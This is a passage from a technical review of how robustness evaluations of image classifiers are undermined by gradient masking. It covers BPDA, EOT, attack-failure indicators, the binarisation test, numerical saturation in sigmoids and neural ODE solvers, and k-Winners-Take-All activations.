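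A surrogate that keeps all of the target's weights and differs only in the suspect layer is far more informative, because η stays small when the replacement closely follows the original layer. Suppose PGD on a network with a new activation function leaves 54% accuracy. The attacker replaces the activation with a close, smooth approximation, runs PGD on the altered network and tests the resulting images on the original. If accuracy drops to 45%, the first PGD attack missed adversarial examples for at least 9% of the images. Carlini and colleagues advise choosing a substitute as similar to the target as possible and using images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. High confidence corresponds to a large m, which allows for more disagreement between the models.

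A transfer attack can overstate robustness even when the surrogate is close to the defended model. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, re-examined a defence that compresses every picture as a JPEG before classification. Its designers could not differentiate the compression, so they had attacked the network without it. In a version that also had an extra layer distorting the output scores, this transfer attack left 74% accuracy on 100 test images. APGD, run on the same undefended network, left 51% with cross-entropy and 70% with DLR. PGD with BPDA, which uses the real layers in the forward pass, left 1%. Athalye and colleagues tested closer surrogates, using a differentiable approximation on both the forward and backward passes. This was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

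AutoAttack can also overstate robustness in transfer attacks. When it finds no adversarial example on the surrogate, it returns the original image, even though one of its altered images might have fooled the target. If the target classifies the original correctly, the evaluation counts it as robust on that image.

### BPDA and EOT

BPDA avoids the surrogate's main weakness by running the real network forwards at every step. In the simplest case, a preprocessing step g sits in front of a classifier f and changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. The derivative of g is then roughly that of the identity function, which is 1, and

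$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

The attacker passes the current image x̂ through the real g, computes the classifier's gradient at the result and uses it as the gradient for x̂.

For a layer anywhere in the network, the attacker first finds a differentiable function s that approximates it. Let u be what enters the layer and v what leaves it. The backward pass multiplies the usual factors from the chain rule but takes the layer's own factor from s:

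$$\nabla_x L \approx \left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial u}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial v}$$

All the other factors come from a forward pass through the real layer.

With the rounding layer and the pixel at 0.62, ordinary PGD gets a zero gradient and never moves the pixel. BPDA with the identity as stand-in uses the slope of the loss with respect to the rounded value. If that slope is positive, four steps of 2/255 raise the pixel to 0.651, and the rounded value changes from 0.6 to 0.7. The network's output does not change during the first three steps, but the attack keeps moving the pixel in the same direction. Because its gradient is only approximate, BPDA often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD.

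Athalye and colleagues point out that BPDA also works on networks that are already differentiable, when an approximation gives a more useful gradient than the exact function. This makes it suitable for testing new activation functions and pooling layers, many of which have correct derivatives that don't help an attack find adversarial examples.

EOT deals with random layers. If t is one random draw from a set T of possible transformations, the attack targets the average output over draws, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

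$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

At each PGD step, the attacker samples the defense's randomness n times and updates the input using the average of the n gradients. Averaging 25 independent samples makes the random error in the gradient about five times smaller, but the attack takes 25 times as long. Pintor and colleagues use the same averaging on deterministic networks with jagged loss surfaces, such as those with the k-winners-take-all activation, by sampling small random changes to the input.

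Athalye and colleagues avoid vanishing and exploding gradients with a change of variable. If a purification loop g comes before the classifier f, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then searches over z and differentiates f(h(z)), so the gradient does not pass through the loop.

### Five warning signs

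Athalye and colleagues listed five behaviours that suggest masked gradients. Researchers can check for them without building an attack for the particular model, so the list has become a standard part of papers on new defences.

- **One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.** An iterative white-box attack should be strictly stronger, so if FGSM does better than PGD, PGD is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
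- **Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.** The white-box attacker knows more, so a worse result means that the gradient misled the search.
- **Unbounded attacks do not reach 100% success.** With no limit on the change, an attacker could turn any picture into one of another class, so accuracy should fall to 0%.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit.
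- **A larger limit does not raise the success rate.** Everything permitted at a small ε is also permitted at a larger one, so accuracy should never rise with ε and should fall clearly when ε grows a lot.

Three of the five appear in a study of classifiers for ballot papers. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six undefended models to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble, using scanned images of 40 × 50 pixels. The table gives the accuracy of one, a ResNet-20 trained on clear bubbles and on artificial marks close to the borderline. The attacks started from 1,000 clear bubbles that the ResNet-20 had classified correctly.

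| Limit ε | FGSM | PGD | APGD with cross-entropy | APGD with margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 72.1% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 66.8% | 16.6% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 64.2% | 16.6% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 48.0% | 16.6% | 64.4% | 0% |

At ε = 255/255 an attacker can replace the image entirely, yet one ResNet-20 kept 16.6% accuracy under PGD and 64.4% under APGD with cross-entropy. Under APGD its accuracy rose as ε grew. A second ResNet-20, trained only on clear bubbles, kept 100% accuracy at 255/255 under both attacks, while single-step FGSM reduced it to 0%.

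The cause was the softmax rounding that Croce and Hein had found in a CIFAR-10 network. For one image, the ResNet-20's two logits were about 49 and −49, far enough apart for the gradient to vanish. Mahmood and colleagues could not use the DLR loss unchanged because it needs a third logit and the task has only two classes. They used only its numerator, the margin between the two logits, and accuracy dropped to 0% at every limit in the table.

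The fault also distorted the comparison between architectures. At ε = 8/255, APGD with the margin loss reduced both the ResNet-20 and a vision transformer called Twins to 0% accuracy. With cross-entropy, APGD reduced Twins to 0% but left the ResNet-20 with 30.4%, an apparent 30-point advantage for the convolutional network.

### Noise layers that get past the checklist

The list works well when an attack has failed badly. Athalye and colleagues warned that it might not cover every case of masking, but many later papers used it as a complete test, reporting none of the five signs as proof that their gain was real. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, set out to find a counterexample. They chose parametric noise injection, which adds random noise to the weights or to the layer outputs:

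$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i \eta, \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here v_i is one weight or output value, σ reflects how widely the values in that layer vary, and the network learns the scale α_i during adversarial training. The paper that introduced the method had reported that the method showed none of the five signs.

Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, with noise in every convolutional layer. They also fine-tuned a DeiT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, on all 1,000 classes, with noise on the weights of one fully connected layer in each block. For each network they trained the same architecture without noise under the same adversarial training. They attacked with ten steps of PGD and five restarts, at the same limit as in training, and then repeated the attack on the noisy models with EOT. It averaged 25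 draws per step for the ResNet-50 and 5 for the DeiT-S. These are the results when all the weights in a layer share one noise scale:

| Network | Limit ε | No noise, PGD | Noise, PGD | Noise, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

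Popovic and colleagues trained 16 noisy models in total, with different placements and scales. Under plain PGD, all 16 beat the network without noise, by 1.2 to 12.5 points. Under PGD with EOT, all 16 were worse, by 2.7 to 8.3 points for the ResNet-50 and 1.1 to 1.7 points for the DeiT-S. The noise also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered images, from 78.12% to 82.02% in the second row of the table. A weakened training attack would explain both changes, as it did for thermometer encoding, but they did not test this.

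They took the checklist result from the original noise-injection paper and did not repeat the five checks on their own ImageNet models. In their results, FGSM left higher accuracy than PGD on every noisy model, so the first sign of masking was absent. The noisy models clearly have an advantage under PGD and lose it under EOT, but nobody has shown that these networks pass all five checks.

A noisy layer could pass all five checks even if it weakens the attack by a few points. The noise makes each gradient less accurate but still useful, so PGD still beats FGSM and a larger perturbation limit still helps the attacker. EOT also has to be combined with a strong attack. Under one-step FGSM with EOT, the noisy DeiT-S models still scored 0.2 to 1.6 points higher than the plain one.

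### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues define six indicators of faults in the run of a gradient-based attack and pair each one with a remedy. A program can compute the indicators during the attack or soon after.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 random points very close to the image | EOT |
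| Silent success | The attack passes through an adversarial example but returns a different point | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimisation | In the last ten iterations, the best loss still improves by at least 1% of its total range | More iterations or a larger step |
| Transfer failure | The result fools the surrogate but not the real model | A better surrogate or loss |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even without a limit on the change | A different loss |

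The PGD code in the four most popular Python attack libraries had a bug that caused silent success. It returned the last point of the search, even when the search had already found an adversarial example and moved away from it.

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven published defences whose original evaluations had overstated robustness. Each triggered at least one indicator. Applying the matching remedies lowered measured accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. Sound evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one triggered none of the indicators. The tests used 100 images per model.

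Running ready-made attacks did not remove the need to diagnose attack failures. A defence that rejects suspicious inputs kept 68% accuracy under APGD with the DLR loss, but only 3% with cross-entropy and 1% after the remedies were applied. On a network trained by distillation, which saturates its last layer, the cross-entropy loss failed instead, leaving accuracy at 99%, compared with 0% under DLR.

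Six further robust models, most of them from RobustBench, all triggered the last indicator, and Pintor and colleagues call those evaluations unreliable. That judgement seems too strong, because the indicator is triggered if an unlimited attack fails on just one of ten images. Such a failure shows that the search can get stuck, but gives little evidence of how many adversarial examples the attack misses at 8/255. The rival ensembles of Liu and colleagues barely lowered the robust accuracy that AutoAttack had measured for leading models on RobustBench. Since all six models triggered the indicator, it also cannot help distinguish masked gains from real ones among them.

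### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose a more direct test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They alter the network so that each image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example, then run the original attack. If the attack fails to find one, its failure on the original network should not be trusted either. They call this the binarisation test because the altered network has only two classes, and they compare it to a software unit test.

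For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Keep every layer of the network except the last. These layers turn an image into a list of features.
2. Draw many random points from inside the permitted set around the image (999 in most of the experiments), and one point from a corner of the set, at distance exactly ε. A gap of 5% of ε separates the two groups.
3. Train a new linear last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the corner point in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
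4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original network's, because some attacks fail on very large or very small logits.
5. Run the original attack on the new two-class network and record whether it finds a point in the other class.

The corner point is an adversarial example by construction. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. As a control, they run an attack that only samples random points. If random sampling does nearly as well, the test was too easy to be informative. They make the test harder by moving the new decision boundary almost all the way to the corner point, which shrinks the adversarial region.

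They applied the test to thirteen published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images for each. Eleven of the thirteen original evaluations failed. Nobody had previously broken two of the defences, but both were broken after the test revealed a problem. One was a training method guided by a teacher network, with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. The attack used to evaluate it scored 0.04 on the test because an error in the evaluation code let the statistics of the normalisation layers change during the attack. With the statistics held constant and PGD extended from 20 to 75 steps, the attack scored 1.0 and robust accuracy was at most 1%.

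This 85% and the seven out of seven in Pintor and colleagues' experiments measure how often each test catches a known fault, not how common bad evaluations are, because the researchers chose mostly defences that others had already broken.

The binarisation test wrongly passed two evaluations. In the first, the attack worked, but the evaluation ran it against the class the network predicted instead of the correct class, so on some misclassified images it corrected the network's mistake. The test could not reveal this error because the altered network always classifies the starting image correctly. The second was the evaluation of feature scattering. Random sampling succeeded against that altered network on more than 75% of images, and Zimmermann and colleagues think the test would need many more inner points. The new last layer may also have hidden the problem. Ma and colleagues traced the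 weakness of attacks on this model to similar scores for all the wrong classes, and a two-class network has only one wrong class.

An attack must pass the test for the evaluation to be trustworthy, but passing is not sufficient, and failing does not prove that the defence is weak. For four of the thirteen defences, even the improved attacks that had broken them scored below 0.95. On one of these, the original PGD attack left 32.32% accuracy, APGD left 8.16% and FAB left 0.71%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the scores of PGD and APGD dropped while FAB's stayed at 1.0, so the strongest attack scored highest even though the test did not use the defence's robust accuracy.

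The test suits architecture claims because it leaves a new activation, stem or pooling layer unchanged, so the attack has to get through that layer. Running the test on the old and new networks would show whether the same attack works equally well on both. It would not show by how many percentage points the attack falls short, because finding one planted example is a different task from finding naturally occurring ones.

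### What certified bounds could add

A certified bound is a proof that no permitted change can alter the prediction on a given image. The share of test images with such a proof is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, just as an attack gives an upper bound. For two architectures,

true gain ≥ certified accuracy of the new network − attacked accuracy of the old network.

If a proof guarantees correct, robust classification of 55% of images for a network with a new layer, and the best attack reduces the old network's accuracy to 52%, the new network is at least 3 points more robust, regardless of how its gradients behave. The old network needs no certificate, because a weak attack on it can only make the estimated gain smaller. The result applies only to the images in the test set, as Carlini and colleagues point out.

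Useful bounds are hard to compute. An exact solver has to consider both states of every ReLU unit that a permitted change could switch on or off, and each such unit can double the number of cases. A WideResNet-28-10 has more than a million units, far more than the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues could verify.

Faster methods pass ranges instead of exact values from layer to layer, but the ranges grow too wide. For example, if a layer subtracts a value between −1 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies as independent allows anything between −2 and 2. Over dozens of layers, this extra width can build up until the method proves nothing about a robust network.

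Training can keep the ranges narrow, but this changes the network the researchers set out to test. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that provable methods often worked only on networks designed for them, and that the best defences without proofs often had far greater estimated robustness. In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues still described certified defences as less robust than adversarial training. Classifying many noisy copies of an image and certifying the majority answer scales to ImageNet, but the certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so it cannot show whether a new activation function made that network more robust.

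## Saturated activations and neural ODE layers: gradients lost in the arithmetic

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so when the true gradient is tiny, the computed gradient can be zero or mostly rounding error, even though the true one could still guide an attack. Two early proposals for robust architectures had numerical problems of this kind. One pushed activations into the flat parts of the nonlinearity, and the other replaced layers with a differential equation that the computer solves in steps. Without adversarial training, both scored far above ordinary networks under gradient-based attacks, but they lost most or all of that gain when researchers computed a better gradient or changed the attack.

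### Training a network to saturate

The sigmoid activation, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. ReLU is flat for every negative input. A unit is saturated when its input lies in a flat part, so a small change to the input barely alters the output. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained networks to keep their units saturated. They took the idea from dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals, where many parts sit at voltages far above or below a switching threshold.

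They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

h is the input to unit i in layer l, and φ_c measures how far that input is from the nearest flat part of the activation function. For ReLU, φ_c is max(0, h). The sigmoid is never completely flat, so φ_c is its slope, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), instead. The weight λ started at zero and rose slowly during training.

Nayebi and Ganguli trained three kinds of network on MNIST and attacked them with FGSM at ε = 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The adversarial training in the comparison used FGSM examples.

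| Training | Sigmoid network | ReLU network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 0.41% | 5.62% |
| Adversarial | 81.71% | 91.04% | 83.83% |
| Saturated | 94.43% | 94.59% | 98.45% |

The penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered images by at most 2.9 points. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks that pushed an image towards a chosen wrong class. These fooled the ordinary network within a few iterations. On the saturated network, gradient descent with the Adam optimiser failed for some pairs of classes even after 30 million iterations, although the image kept changing. L-BFGS, which also estimates the curvature of the loss, failed in most cases after 1,000 iterations.

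Their explanation was that the saturated network's output stays nearly constant over long distances in pixel space and then changes abruptly, which they expected to make gradient-based attacks difficult. This could explain why attacks fail, but it does not show that adversarial examples are absent, because the abrupt change could still lie within the permitted limit.

### Why the attacks failed

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) retrained the sigmoid and ReLU networks with the penalty and again found high accuracy under FGSM. In the saturated sigmoid network, they found that more than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every element was zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM left these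 images unchanged.

A sigmoid unit can lose its gradient to rounding. At an input of 20, its true output is 1 − 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, but 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the computer rounds the output to 1. Software usually calculates the slope as σ(1 − σ), which then gives 1 × 0 = 0. A 32-bit number can easily hold the true slope of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but rounding the output to 1 loses it. At an input of −20, the same formula gives the correct slope because the output is itself about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and isn't rounded to 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, the calculated slope is 0 for inputs above about 17, and 64-bit arithmetic only raises that limit to about 37.

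FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a correct gradient of 10⁻⁹ works as well as one of 0.1. Brendel and Bethge obtained a usable gradient by reducing the gain of the sigmoids, that is, multiplying their inputs by a constant below 1. With a gain of 0.5, an input of 20 becomes 10. The output is 0.99995, almost the same as before, but the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic calculates accurately. They computed the FGSM perturbation on the network with reduced gain and tested the resulting image on the original network. This is a transfer attack from a surrogate that keeps all of the target's weights.

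In the saturated ReLU network the softmax was the part that had saturated, so they scaled down the logits, as Croce and Hein later did for a CIFAR-10 network. The results were:

| Network | Unaltered images | FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | not needed |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not needed |
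| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

A single gradient step was enough to bring the saturated sigmoid network below the ordinary one. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain the attack would work on Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. They also did not report testing the convolutional network, which had the highest score. Still, they showed that the penalty can produce scores like the published ones in networks with almost no robustness, so the published scores are not evidence of robustness. They suspected that the few nonzero gradients were rounding errors, which could explain why Adam kept changing the image without making progress.

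### Neural ODE blocks and adaptive solvers

A residual network (ResNet) computes each block's output by adding a correction to its input, y + f(y). A neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE, treats f as a rate of change instead:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = f(y, t)$$

The block's input is the value of y at time 0, and its output is the value at a later time, such as 1. The solution usually has no formula, so a numerical solver approximates it in steps. The simplest, Euler's method, replaces y with y + h f(y) at each step of size h. A single step with h = 1 is exactly a ResNet block.

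A neural ODE layer's output depends on the steps its solver takes. If the rate of change is −y and y starts at 1, the true value at time 1 is 0.368, but Euler's method gives 0 with one step and 0.25 with two. Adaptive solvers choose their step sizes as they go. DOPRI5, for example, makes two estimates of each step, one more accurate than the other, and treats their difference as the error. It accepts the step if the error is within a set tolerance and otherwise retries with a smaller step. It multiplies the step size by roughly (1/err)^(1/5), where err is the error divided by the tolerance, so an error 32 times the tolerance halves the step. A change to the image can therefore alter the steps as well as the values computed at each one.

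*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents a neural ODE block designed so that it should resist small input changes. The block has two coupled sets of values, and the weights that map the first to the second are the negative transpose of those that map the second to the first. The paper proves that such a block is stable in Lyapunov's sense, meaning that for any limit on the output change, a small enough input change keeps the output within that limit, however long the equation runs.

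The theorem gives little support for robustness at a particular ε. It does not establish that the safe input change is as large as 8/255, and it applies to the exact solution rather than the solver's approximation. It also assumes a small positive damping term, which Huang and colleagues set to zero in their experiments.

They trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, either using stabilised blocks throughout or replacing only the first layer of a ten-layer ResNet with one. The comparison network was a ResNet-10 trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness. These are the results for the wider versions at ε = 0.031. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the margin between logits instead of cross-entropy, and SPSA uses only the network's outputs.

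| Network | Unaltered images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODE block in first layer | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ODE blocks throughout | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| ResNet-10 with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Changing one layer seemed to beat adversarial training by 17 points under 20-step PGD, with 15 points more accuracy on unaltered images. The Carlini–Wagner attack then made the same network misclassify every image. SPSA was much weaker than PGD against the TRADES network but much stronger than PGD against the ODE networks. The second result is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed.

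### Was the solver to blame?

Huang and colleagues blamed the adaptive step size, mainly because of an experiment with different solvers. They put the stabilised block into a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, and trained it with five solvers. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0% with Euler's method and with a fixed-step Runge–Kutta method, but between 58% and 71% with the three adaptive solvers. An ordinary neural ODE without the stabilising weights gave the same pattern, at 0% with fixed steps and 36–43% with DOPRI5. The stabilised design therefore cannot be the source of the apparent robustness, since its accuracy was 0% without an adaptive solver.

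They proposed that a loose tolerance lets the solver's steps shift during an attack, which disturbs the gradient. With DOPRI5, raising the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.1 increased the stabilised network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 63.87% to 71.20%. The other adaptive solvers showed no steady trend. One had accuracies of 65.03%, 67.06% and 66.00% at tolerances of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

The solver is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Carlini–Wagner attack also relies on gradients, and it reduced the first-layer network to 0%, so the gradients through an adaptive solver must still have been useful with a different loss. Cross-entropy seems to fail only with the adaptive solver. The solver experiment trained a separate network for each solver, so the weights differed too. A more direct test would keep the weights of an adaptive network, compute the attack's gradient with a fixed-step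 solver, and run the resulting images through the original adaptive network. This would be equivalent to Brendel and Bethge's reduced gain.

### Later claims about neural ODEs

Chu, Wei and Zhao (2020) argued in *Towards Natural Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* that the adaptive solver provides real robustness because its small, adjustable steps limit how far an input change can grow. Their bound on the growth is e^(KT), where K is the largest factor by which f can magnify a difference and T is the running time. For K = 10 and T = 1 the bound is about 22,000, which rules out very little. The same derivation gives a bound of (1 + K)ⁿ for a ResNet with n blocks, so it does not explain why a neural ODE should be robust when a ResNet is not.

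The measurements by Chu and colleagues suggest gradient masking. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM was 60.70% at ε = 8/255 and 60.67% at 20/255, although a larger limit should help the attacker. They also tested MNIST at ε = 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1. At that limit an attacker can turn every test image into the same uniform grey. The network assigns the grey image to one class, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 11.35%, the share of the test set in the largest class, the digit 1. They measured 97.48% under FGSM and 75.23% under PGD. Their PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, so it could move a pixel by at most 0.4 from its random starting point.

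Another design, from *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang and colleagues, 2021), puts a neural ODE layer after an adversarially trained network. Extra training terms push the features towards stable equilibrium points, so that an altered image and its original should settle at the same point. Kang and colleagues reported 57.76% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, compared with 53.69% for the underlying TRADES network. They used AutoAttack, both directly and as a transfer attack from the TRADES network.

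Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, found that the transfer attack was flawed. The TRADES network was so robust that most of the images AutoAttack passed on to the full model were unaltered originals. They ran APGD on the TRADES network with three losses, kept the altered images whether or not they had fooled that network, and tested them on the full model. On 1,000 images, accuracy was 52.2% with the ODE layer and 53.9% for the TRADES network alone. The difference of 17 images is too small to prove that the layer does harm, but the reported gain of 4 points disappeared. Their attack did not use the ODE layer's gradients, so a stronger attack might lower the 52.2% further.

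Not every later paper used such a check. In *Ortho-ODE*, Purohit (2023) used orthogonal convolutions to limit how strongly f can magnify differences. Purohit noted that neural ODEs do poorly against gradient-free attacks, but tested robustness only with FGSM, PGD and random noise. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) restricts the solver's step sizes to a fixed grid. This leaves a finite number of possible step sequences, so a verifier can try to prove that no permitted change to the input alters the prediction.

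### Floating-point error in ordinary attacks

Rounding can also weaken an attack on a network with no unusual layers. The cross-entropy gradient contains the term p_y − 1, where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and this subtraction loses precision in the same way as the sigmoid's 1 − σ. Suppose the correct logit is 20 above its only serious rival. The rival's probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the true gradient raises the rival's logit and lowers the correct one with equal weight. In 32-bit arithmetic p_y rounds to 1, so the part that lowers the correct logit disappears and the attack gets only the other half of the gradient. When the gap exceeds about 100, the whole gradient is zero, which is the failure Croce and Hein found.

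Yu and Xu (2023) argued in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that such relative errors are a basic reason why gradient-based attacks overestimate robustness. They stressed that gradients underflowing to zero cannot explain every case, since many networks have logit gaps too small to cause this. They divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, so that the gap in the loss is always 1, and treat the divisor as a constant when computing gradients.

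Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, worked out which gap is best. If Δ is the original gap and t the rescaled one, the main part of the gradient for a correctly classified image has the weight

$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,(1 - p_y)$$

where p_y now comes from the rescaled logits. A larger weight makes a rounding error of a given size matter less. With two classes the weight is t/(1 + eᵗ) divided by Δ. It peaks at t ≈ 1.28, where the first factor is 0.278. At t = 1 that factor is 0.269, and at t = 20 it is 4 × 10⁻⁸. With more classes the best value depends on all the logits, so Yu and colleagues recompute it at every iteration.

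The effect was largest on a CIFAR-10 network that appears to be the one in which Croce and Hein had found it. Under 100 steps of PGD, the network kept 79.12% accuracy with cross-entropy and 40.12% with the rescaled loss, close to the 39.77% on RobustBench. On the other 14 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. An architectural change that widens the gaps between logits could therefore produce a small apparent robustness gain from gradient masking under cross-entropy PGD, even if every layer's derivative is correct.

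Rescaling does not fix every weak attack. A network trained with MMA kept 47.05% accuracy under the rescaled loss, but RobustBench lists 39.76%. It is also unclear how much of the 0.6 to 3.2 points comes from rounding, because dividing the logits changes both the arithmetic and the weight the loss gives to each rival class. Running the unchanged cross-entropy attack in 64-bit precision would help separate the two effects.

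## k-Winners-Take-All: an activation function that jumps

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) is an activation function designed to spoil gradients, whereas saturated sigmoids and adaptive solvers spoiled theirs as a side effect. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed it in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* as a replacement for ReLU, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They argued that eliminating adversarial examples requires giving up accuracy, so they aimed to make them hard to find instead.

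### How one swap changes the output

The function keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the others to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The k largest values are chosen across all channels and positions in the layer together. A sparsity ratio γ, usually 0.1 or 0.2, sets k as a fraction of the layer's size. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 64 channels with 32 × 32 positions has 65,536 values and keeps 6,553 of them.

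Suppose a layer has four values, k is 2, and the next layer adds the values up with weights 1, 2, −2 and 1. A tiny change to the image lowers the second value by 0.01 and raises the third by 0.01:

| | Layer's values | After k-WTA | Output with k-WTA | Output with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.00, 2.01, 2.00, 0.50 | 3.00, 2.01, 0, 0 | 7.02 | 3.52 |
| After | 3.00, 2.00, 2.01, 0.50 | 3.00, 0, 2.01, 0 | −1.02 | 3.48 |

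The ReLU output moves by 0.04 and the k-WTA output by 8.04. Almost all of the k-WTA change occurs when the second and third values become equal and swap places. The output then jumps by their common value times the difference between their weights, here 2.005 × (−2 − 2) = −8.02. A smaller k makes the jump larger, because the values that swap into and out of the top k are then larger.

The gradient before the swap does not reflect the jump. The third value is switched off, so the derivative of the output with respect to it is zero, even though raising it by slightly more than 0.01 would change the output by 8. Like a ReLU network, a k-WTA network is made of linear pieces, but its pieces do not join at the edges as a ReLU network's do.

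### Why the network still trains

Xiao and colleagues proved that the jumps are dense for a single layer with random weights and no bias. If the layer is wide enough, then with high probability any input that differs from x in direction by more than a small amount has a different set of winners. Wider layers make the necessary change smaller. This supports the claim that a gradient is valid only very close to the point where the attacker computes it. The proof does not show that the predicted class is stable, so it does not bound the number of adversarial examples.

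Xiao and colleagues gave two reasons why these jumps do not ruin training, even though training also follows gradients. In a sufficiently wide layer, different training images have almost entirely different winners, so training can adjust the weights for one image without disturbing the others. The training loss also sums over many images, so a jump in the loss of one image barely changes the total. An attacker works on the loss of a single image, so the jumps remain unless the attacker smooths them by averaging.

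They also considered BPDA, but they knew of no suitable smooth approximation of k-WTA. They argued that even if one existed, its errors would accumulate because every layer would need it.

### The first evaluation

Xiao and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 with four gradient-based methods: PGD, a version of PGD with momentum, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. They also transferred adversarial examples from a VGG19, an older convolutional network. These are the results with γ = 0.1:

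| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | Strongest attack | Transfer from VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 62.6% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 73.4% |

With adversarial training, k-WTA seemed to add 7.1 points. The gain was 6.1 points on a DenseNet-121 and 7.3 on a wide residual network, and it also appeared under two other forms of adversarial training. This consistency doesn't prove that the effect is real, because a layer that weakens the attack in the same way everywhere would also produce it.

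Accuracy already varied more from attack to attack on the k-WTA network than on the adversarially trained ReLU network. The four gradient-based attacks left between 43.6% and 46.8% accuracy on the ReLU network and between 50.7% and 70.4% on the k-WTA network.

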